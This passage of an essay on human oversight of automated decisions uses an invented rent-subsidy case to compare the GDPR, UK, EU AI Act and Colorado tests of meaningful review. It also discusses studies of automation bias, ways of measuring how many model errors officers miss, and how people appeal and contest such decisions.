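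The dossier and the trigger would give the claimant's adviser much of what a letter leaves out, such as why the model counts a change of address. Letting courts defer to audits is riskier for the claimant. Suppose matching people by name and date of birth attaches the wrong income to 10 of the city's 10,000 claims. An auditor could correctly report that 99.9 per cent of the matches were right, and a court might rely on that report to defer to the city in one of the ten cases where the match was wrong. An audit is good evidence about the model's general reliability, but a court should give it very little weight against a claimant's payslips.

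## When does human oversight count?

The officer who stopped the claimant's subsidy spent two minutes on the score screen and never opened her payslips, yet the city can truthfully say that a person made the decision.

That officer was an overseer, someone inside the deployer who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. An override is an overseer's choice not to follow the output. Whether the overseer had a real part in a decision now matters under several laws. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people in this position catch a machine's mistakes.

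### What the law asks of the person who checks

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that a recital explains this as "without any human intervention", although recitals are only indicative. Read literally, that would let a deployer avoid the article by having someone click a button. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, however, a decision still counts as solely automated unless human involvement is meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

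The UK has put a similar idea into legislation. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The article does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

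For now, the best guide is ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft that the UK's data protection regulator published in March 2026. Under the draft, the overseer should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should be able to influence the decision and have the authority to alter it. They should also understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and organisations should record how the human was involved. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September 2026, and the final guidance was still "forthcoming" in mid-November, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

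One example in the ICO's draft is less demanding than the criteria. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the manager does not ask the employee whether the clock was right. The city could describe its officer's two minutes in much the same way.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about how developers design high-risk systems. It aims to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). Such a system must let overseers understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it), and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary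 competence, training, authority and support.

The Colorado General Assembly's definition of "meaningful human review" is the most specific of the four. It requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, and the kinds of input and principal factors behind it.

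| Element | GDPR guidelines | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looking at the evidence | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors | Not stated | Relevant, available primary evidence |
| Training | Competence | Trained and qualified | Yes, a duty of the deployer | Yes |
| Understanding the system | Not stated | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Capacities and limitations | Use, limitations, inputs and principal factors |
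| Independence from the output | More than a token gesture | Real influence on the outcome | Awareness of automation bias | No defaulting to the output |
| Timing | During the decision | Before it takes effect | While the system is in use | After an adverse decision, on request |

The officer who stopped the claimant's subsidy looked at no evidence except the score, and so would fail the UK and Colorado tests. But the city's software could satisfy Article 14 if it had a working override and suitable warnings about its limits.

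The consequences of failing the test also differ. In Colorado, the deployer still owes the person a proper review, to the extent that one is "commercially reasonable". Under the two GDPRs, the decision counts as solely automated and the person gains extra safeguards, such as the right to contest it. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" rather than solely automated. In a government survey it cites, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking, but these figures don't show how many errors the checks caught.

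### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected what looked like fraud. The company said that a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases and made the decisions itself. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not. Uber had not shown how qualified or knowledgeable the reviewers were, and the judges concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore fell under Article 22, and Uber had to explain its reasoning to the drivers.

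In the Ola case, the judges looked at scores Ola used when allocating rides, including a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile". They held that these also involved automated decisions, so Ola had to tell drivers how it arrived at the scores.

The Uber ruling helps other affected people most by requiring the company to prove what its reviewers had done. A driver in London could not have known who in Kraków looked at his file, or for how long. If a court took the same approach to the rent subsidy, the city would have to show how the officer was trained and what the officer read. Its own log would show that the officer read a single screen.

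Regulators are paying attention to the same question. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of their 2027 joint enforcement action. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argued that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that reviewers need permission to act on their own judgement and enough time to do it.

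### A duty to ask about the model

If the officer's involvement counts as meaningful, the claimant loses the safeguards for solely automated decisions, but English public law may still help her. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that officials who rely on AI advice have the duty to inquire that the House of Lords set out in the *Tameside* case in 1976.

A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, although the previous council had agreed to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had never found out whether the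 council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

The claimant could use both of Lord Diplock's questions. The correct question for the officer was whether her income was over the limit, and "high risk" does not answer that. Reasonable steps would include opening the payslips. Huq would also have the authority ask whether the AI system is suitable and reliable, with more extensive inquiries the more heavily officials depend on it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* similarly warns councils that they may find it hard to defend a decision if they can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were.

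Judges set a low standard for these inquiries, however. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to find out. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because officials who rely substantially on a system may need information about its reliability to decide rationally. Huq's argument is about how the law should develop, and a court could reject it. The claimant's simpler point about the payslips is stronger because they were already in the file, whereas a court might forgive a city for not commissioning another test of its model.

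### What people do with a machine's advice

A study of mammograms suggests that experts often fail to notice when a system is wrong, although the legal tests assume that a trained person with authority and evidence will notice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes the study, in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw each image with a suggestion that appeared to come from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and under 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

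Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a different result with officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants in the first two and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that contradicted it. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more often than those who believed it came from human experts, so the researchers found no automation bias.

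However, someone can trust an algorithm no more than a human expert and still trust both too much. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect they were more alert because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

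The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender and others from one designed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

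Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study in which 528 people screened job applications. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI had no racial preference. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some did so even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

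Advice from a language model may be harder to resist because it comes with fluent reasons. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Training is a criterion in three of the four legal tests, and competence is a criterion in the fourth, but the trial suggests that even substantial training may leave most of the problem unsolved.

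In a set of experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI assistant. They had secretly set the assistant to be right or wrong on each question. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

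Participants in all these studies judged invented cases, so no one lost rent money because of their mistakes. They also received bad advice far more often than a decent model would give it. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a housing office. But the studies cover radiologists, recruiters, lenders and doctors, and their results do not justify assuming that the city's officers catch most errors.

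### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse because they "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms". For example, if a tenants' union complains that a city's model is inaccurate, the city can reply that an officer makes the decisions. This can win approval for a model that might have been rejected if the city had needed to defend its accuracy.

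Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and could reject the algorithm. Under this proposal, the city would have had to show its councillors before November 2026 that officers notice when an income belongs to someone else.

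The best reply to Green comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had something to compare the score with.

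This is good evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It also fits Johann Laux's argument, which Crick summarises, that an overseer's information, incentives and institution determine whether the oversight is real or ceremonial. A housing officer who sees "0.78, high risk" and a stop button has much less to go on than somebody who has just spoken to a worried neighbour.

But the hotline study does not refute Green's second argument. A city can cite Allegheny County to justify buying a model, then give its officers only two minutes to review each claim. Removing the officers would not help the claimant either, because the city would then stop every claim that the model wrongly flagged. So I would keep the officers and adopt Green's demand for evidence by requiring the deployer to show that its own overseers catch errors. The EDPS proposes a compatible default, under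 which a deployer whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

### Whether accountability makes overseers more careful

Telling officers that they will have to answer for their decisions can improve oversight, but it often fails, according to Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the psychology, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People tend to give their audience what it wants if they know what that is, and to defend a decision if they learn only after making it that they must explain it. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's view. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about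 the result.

A housing manager who wants to cut spending is close to the opposite of what the review describes, because officers know what the manager hopes to see and the manager counts results. An ombudsman who might pick any claim and ask what the officer read would fit much better, as long as officers know this could happen before they open the file.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested how accountability affects people's use of automation. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

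The effect was less clear among professionals. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Reminding people that they are responsible may also have no effect. In *Check the Box!* (2023), Cordula Kupfer and colleagues asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They told some participants that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to check the information more thoroughly, but the reminder did not. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right, participants rejected more of the wrong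 advice, although such advice still lowered their accuracy.

These studies support telling officers in advance that somebody will check the accuracy of their decisions and how they reached them, showing them the kinds of mistake the model makes, and telling them quickly when they have missed one. They give little support for an on-screen line that reads "You are responsible for this decision", which would mostly help the city to blame the officer later. None of the experiments tested officers who decided real claims and answered to an outside forum, so the case for the ombudsman's random checks is an inference.

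The EDPS notes that officers may also hold back from overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. If the city investigates every override but never reviews the claims where officers agreed with the system, an officer's safest choice is to agree and press "stop".

### Why 97 per cent agreement proves nothing

Suppose the model flags 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. The officers override 30 flags, and 24 of those flags were wrong. In the other six cases, the claimants keep a subsidy they weren't entitled to.

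| | Model was wrong | Model was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer overrode | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Officer stopped the subsidy | 176 | 794 | 970 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The officers agreed with the model on 970 of 1,000 claims (97 per cent), but they caught only 24 of the 200 errors (12 per cent). As a result, 176 people wrongly lost their subsidy, about 18 per cent of everyone whose payments the officers stopped.

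The same agreement rate could come from very different offices. If the model had been wrong about only 30 claims and the officers had overridden exactly those, they would also have agreed with it 97 per cent of the time, and nobody would have wrongly lost a subsidy. If the model had been wrong about 200 and the officers had picked 30 claims to override at random, they would have caught about six errors and missed about 194.

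To judge the oversight, an outsider needs to know the share of errors that officers caught, which requires some way of finding the errors they missed. The city could also quote the more flattering figure that its officers were right in 24 of their 30 overrides, or 80 per cent. That figure suggests they had good reasons when they objected, but it leaves out the 176 times they should have objected and didn't.

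### How to find the errors that officers missed

The simplest way to check for wrong decisions is to draw a random sample from the 970 stopped claims and have someone who hasn't seen the score decide each one again from the original documents. In a sample of 100, this person would find about 18 wrong decisions. The EDPS lists sampling, audits and feedback from affected people among its practical measures. Sampling can uncover kinds of error that nobody expected, and the city can repay the people in the sample whose claims were wrongly stopped. But it is slow, and the second reviewer may make mistakes too.

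A second method is to plant errors. The city takes 50 old claims that it knows were valid, gives each a fault such as another person's income, and adds them to the officers' queue with a high score. The officers know that the city runs such tests but can't tell which claims are planted. If an officer presses "stop", the software records the miss and sends no letter. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

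If the officers catch 6 of the 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 12 per cent. With so few cases, luck matters, and true rates from about 5 to 24 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval) would be reasonably compatible with that result. Even at 24 per cent, officers would miss about three-quarters of such errors, so the city can already conclude from this small test that it has a serious problem. If it needed a more precise figure, it could plant 200 errors. If officers caught 24 of those, the interval would narrow to roughly 8 to 17 per cent.

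The test also needs claims that the model flagged correctly. Otherwise, an officer could get a perfect score by overriding everything. In the city's real figures, officers overrode 6 of 800 correct flags, less than 1 per cent, so they are not overriding too much.

A test with planted errors can still make the city's officers look more alert than they are. Whoever designs it may choose obvious errors, so an ombudsman or another outsider should pick at least some of them. Results will probably also be too favourable if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred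 did. This suggests that overseers could become worse at catching a model's errors as the model improves and its errors become rarer.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Review time is easier to measure than accuracy because the software already logs it. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to review claims. The system checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, the system passed it to a company doctor to deny. According to ProPublica, the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

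Cigna disputed this account. It said that PXDX was a simple tool for checking codes on routine, low-cost procedures and that it sped up payments to doctors. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so no one went without care. A matching tool like this may not count as AI, but the reviewers were in the same position as the housing officer. A machine had already sorted the cases, and the organisation needed a qualified person's name on the result.

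Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans provided for a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the patients argued that approving a computer's results in bulk was not such a decision. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. But it shows that a promise of human judgement in a contract can give affected people something to enforce, even where no law on automated decisions applies.

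A very short review time can rule out meaningful oversight, since nobody can read a medical file in Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but a longer time doesn't prove that oversight took place, because an officer may leave a claim open while doing something else. The housing officer's two minutes are harder to interpret. They might have been enough to compare one payslip with one figure on a screen, but according to the log, the officer never opened one.

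The time an organisation sets aside for checks can be more revealing than the time one officer took. If a proper check of a flagged claim takes 20 minutes, 1,000 claims need about 333 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work for one person. If the ombudsman finds that the city assigned one officer for a single week, which allows about two minutes per claim, then the city had decided before the claimant's file came up that nobody would read most of the payslips.

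## Who can review the decision, and can the affected person reach them?

The claimant knows she can challenge the decision because her letter gives a deadline for an appeal. She doesn't know that the officer spent two minutes on her case and left the payslips unopened, or that her file contains a stranger's income. Anyone with access to the file could find all of this in an afternoon, but she has to reach such a person before she falls too far behind with the rent.

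### Six places to take a complaint

| Forum | Who can start it | What it can see | What it can order | Independence from the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | The claimant | The whole file | A new decision | None, since the reviewer works for the city |
| Ombudsman | The claimant, usually after complaining to the city | Files and staff, often under legal powers | Usually nothing, but it can recommend a remedy | High |
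| Regulator | Anyone affected, or the regulator itself | Documents, data and sometimes premises | Changes to the system, and penalties | High, but it chooses its cases |
| Tribunal or court | The claimant, before a deadline | Whatever the parties disclose or a judge demands | A new decision, or cancellation of an unlawful one | High |
| Independent auditor | Usually the city, sometimes a public audit office | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Nothing | Depends on who appoints and pays the auditor |
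| Press and campaign groups | Anyone | Public records, leaks and claimants' own papers | Nothing | High |

Internal reconsideration is usually the quickest route. A second officer could open the payslips and restart the subsidy the same day. But that officer probably reports to the same director and works to the same savings target, and may be reluctant to overrule a colleague.

A tribunal is slower but can be nearly as useful. In England, people who lose housing benefit can appeal free of charge to the First-tier Tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh and can replace the council's decision with its own. Judicial review is harder to use and costs far more. A court that finds the decision unlawful will normally cancel it and send the case back to the council, which may then reach the same result lawfully.

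The ombudsman for English councils has the same powers as the High Court to obtain documents and summon witnesses. Councils nearly always follow its recommendations, though these are not binding. The ombudsman normally turns away people who could have gone to a tribunal, so a claimant who mistakenly goes to the ombudsman first may lose months and miss the tribunal's deadline.

Regulators can do more to change a system than to resolve one person's claim. Under the GDPR, people can complain to a data protection authority and take it to court if it tells them nothing for three months. Authorities can also act without a complaint. The European Data Protection Board has planned a joint action on automated recruitment for 2027, which could reach employers whose rejected applicants never knew that software had screened them.

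Regulators who wait for complaints may receive hardly any. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

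Colorado may have similar trouble. The General Assembly gave the attorney general's Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year to implement the state's new law, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

Campaign groups can't order a decision to be changed, but they can pay for lawyers and appear where claimants can't. A drivers' union and a campaign group backed the Amsterdam cases against Uber. EPIC, an American privacy group, testified at Colorado's October 2026 hearing on the rules for the state's new law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has sued for information about an AI experiment in Medicare, the American health programme for older people. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) sets a high standard for governments. It calls for systems that outsiders can interpret and audit when those systems support important decisions.

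### What a right to contest consists of

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans should have an individual right to challenge decisions made by AI. Proposals in the United States had focused on testing systems in advance, which may improve the average decision but does not help someone who has received a bad one. Kaminski and Urban modeled the right on due process, the constitutional principle that government must follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person is entitled to.

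The leading case on benefits is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York had been stopping welfare payments before offering a full hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because people who depended on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. They were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to present their evidence and answer the case against them, and an impartial decision-maker. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

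Each part of the right depends on the others. Without notice, the claimant finds out from her landlord that the money has stopped. Without reasons, she doesn't know which document to send. A chance to answer means she can submit her payslips and someone will read them, so a web form with a box marked "I disagree" is not enough. Whoever reads them must be able to restart the subsidy, which a call-centre worker who can only pass on her comments cannot do.

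Kaminski and Urban distinguish laws that set out exact steps for a challenge from laws that state a general standard and leave the organisation to design the process. They also distinguish laws that define what counts as a wrong result from laws that regulate only the procedure. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision gives very little detail on either the steps or what counts as a wrong result. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

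That last rule, which would make the city keep paying the claimant until it had answered her, would help her more than any improvement to her letter. She now goes without the money while she waits, but under the rule a slow review would cost the city money. The city would also have to pay people who appeal with no case, and might find it hard to recover those payments.

### The UK and Colorado compared

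Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations that make significant, solely automated decisions to give people information about each decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Colorado's right to reconsideration covers more decisions but has a large exception.

| | UK, Article 22C | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant and solely automated | Adverse, and materially influenced by automated technology |
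| Human review | On request | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Who carries it out | A person acting for the organisation | A trained person with authority to change the decision |
| Who can enforce it | The affected person or the regulator | The attorney general |

The British claimant has to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful before she gets any of this. In Colorado, she would only have to show that the score made a difference to the decision, but the deployer could then reply that a proper review would cost too much. Neither law requires a reviewer from outside the organisation.

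Colorado's statute does not define "commercially reasonable". It requires the attorney general to adopt rules on reconsideration by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, comments on the drafts were open until at least 26 October 2026, and the office planned to consider them before finalizing the rules. The August and October drafts show what the two sides were arguing about, but the details may change.

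The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether anyone can reverse it, the deployer's size and the cost of the review. The deployer must prove its case with specific evidence. If the decision is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable unless it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. One of its examples treats a refusal to renew a lease as such a denial.

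Under the same draft, the reviewer should, "whenever feasible", be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and automated technology must not assist. The deployer has 45 days to complete the review and give reasons specific to the person's evidence. Where possible, it must suspend the adverse decision until the review is complete.

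These rules would help the claimant if they applied to her city. Anyone who corrects their data could have the decision made again with the right figures. In the simple four-number model, the right figures would bring her score well below the threshold. If a deployer obtained data from a third party and has no documents to support it, the person's word is enough to show that the data is wrong. But the city could cite the tax agency's file, so she would still need her payslips.

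In a less encouraging example from the draft, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card, and the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. The city's model also worked as intended, so a reviewer who followed this example would miss the mistake unless the claimant had already worked out that the income was someone else's.

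Businesses objected mainly to the parts that would help her most. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, argues in *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026) that a reviewer needs competence and authority but doesn't need to be organisationally separate from the first decision-maker. It also argues that the attorney general has no power to make deployers suspend their decisions. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), argues that the October draft's rule on human review still goes further than the statute.

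SIFMA has a point about small organisations, since a landlord with three employees may have nobody independent to ask, but the words "whenever feasible" already allow for that. A large lender or a city has less excuse for not providing an independent reviewer. It is also easier for an outsider to check whether the same person made both decisions than to check a reviewer's competence and authority.

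Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment filed by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student. Thornhill asked for reasons specific enough to dispute, protection from avoidable harm during a review, and records, made at the time, of what the reviewer considered.

Enforcement may matter more than the law's wording. Crenshaw quotes the Department as saying it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. A single careless review is neither egregious nor intentional, and the person who received it cannot sue under the new law.

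California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must, with some exceptions, either let people opt out of the technology or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But the rules cover only larger businesses and firms that trade heavily in personal data, and only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not apply to the claimant's city, which is not a business. Even if they did, she would again have to argue that the officer's two minutes did not amount to human decision-making.

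### How many people appeal, and how many win

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. These plans often require approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF reported in January 2026 that insurers made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests, wholly or partly. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of the refusals. About 81 per cent of those appeals succeeded, at least in part.

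The figures cover all refusals, and KFF could not separate those that involved AI. A successful appeal doesn't prove the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have supplied a document that was missing the first time. Still, most people who appealed got at least part of what they asked for, and patients did not appeal about 3.6 million refusals.

These appeals go to the insurer first. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. A city could easily copy this rule. It would help people who give up after a second refusal, though not those who never appeal.

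Success rates vary a good deal between systems, so 81 per cent is not a typical figure for appeals. KFF found that people insured through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

The officers in the invented case wrongly stopped the subsidies of 176 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, which is close to the Medicare Advantage pattern, about 18 people appeal and 14 get their subsidy back. The 4 who lose their appeals and the 158 who never appeal, 162 people in total, remain without money that the city owes them.

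People don't appeal at random. Someone who knows that the income isn't theirs is much more likely to appeal than someone who really was over the limit. It would therefore be a mistake for the head of benefits to report the result as "only 14 errors in 970 decisions", or for a tenants' union to conclude from the 80 per cent success rate of appeals that about 80 per cent of all the decisions, or 776, were wrong.

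Of the 970 people, 952 didn't appeal. If everyone who did appeal had lost their subsidy wrongly, then 158 of those 952 (17 per cent) had too. But a second city could have the same 14 wins from 18 appeals after wrongly stopping 500 subsidies, perhaps because its letters hide the right of appeal on the back page. On the same assumption, 482 of the 952 people there who didn't appeal (51 per cent) would have lost their subsidy wrongly. The two cities' appeal figures would be identical, and only a check on the people who didn't appeal would show the difference.

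The people who don't appeal may include those with the strongest cases. People are less likely to appeal if they read the city's language poorly, are ill, or have lost their home, perhaps because of a wrong decision. If the model makes more mistakes about people with irregular work, who can't easily take a morning off for a hearing, appeals will under-represent the errors that most need fixing.

### Proving that a computer was wrong

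People who appeal may find that only the other side has the evidence. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a system that rated them by their students' test results. The district used the ratings in decisions to end teachers' contracts. The company behind the system, SAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own ratings.

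The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's rating. A federal judge in Texas concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right and let their due process claim go to trial, but rejected their other constitutional claims. The judge saw no need to make SAS reveal its secret method, because a public body that can't use such a method fairly can stop using it. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

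In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. He argued that he couldn't contest the score because the company would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score and that the judge had relied on other evidence too. But the court held that a score may not determine the sentence, and it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

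The two rulings can be reconciled because Loomis could check his inputs, while the Houston teachers could verify almost nothing about scores that might get them fired. The claimant could win on the reasoning in *Loomis*, since her input was wrong and she can prove it with her payslips. But someone whose data is correct and whose score is still absurd needs more than access to the inputs, and would need what the teachers asked for. Warnings are a weak substitute, because a judge who reads that scores may be unreliable still doesn't know whether a particular score is.

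England went further in making computer evidence hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. This presumption is sensible for a supermarket till, but a defendant who has never seen a system's error logs will struggle to find evidence that it failed.

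The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, made by Fujitsu, sometimes showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. In 2010, a jury found Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, guilty of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more of the Horizon data.

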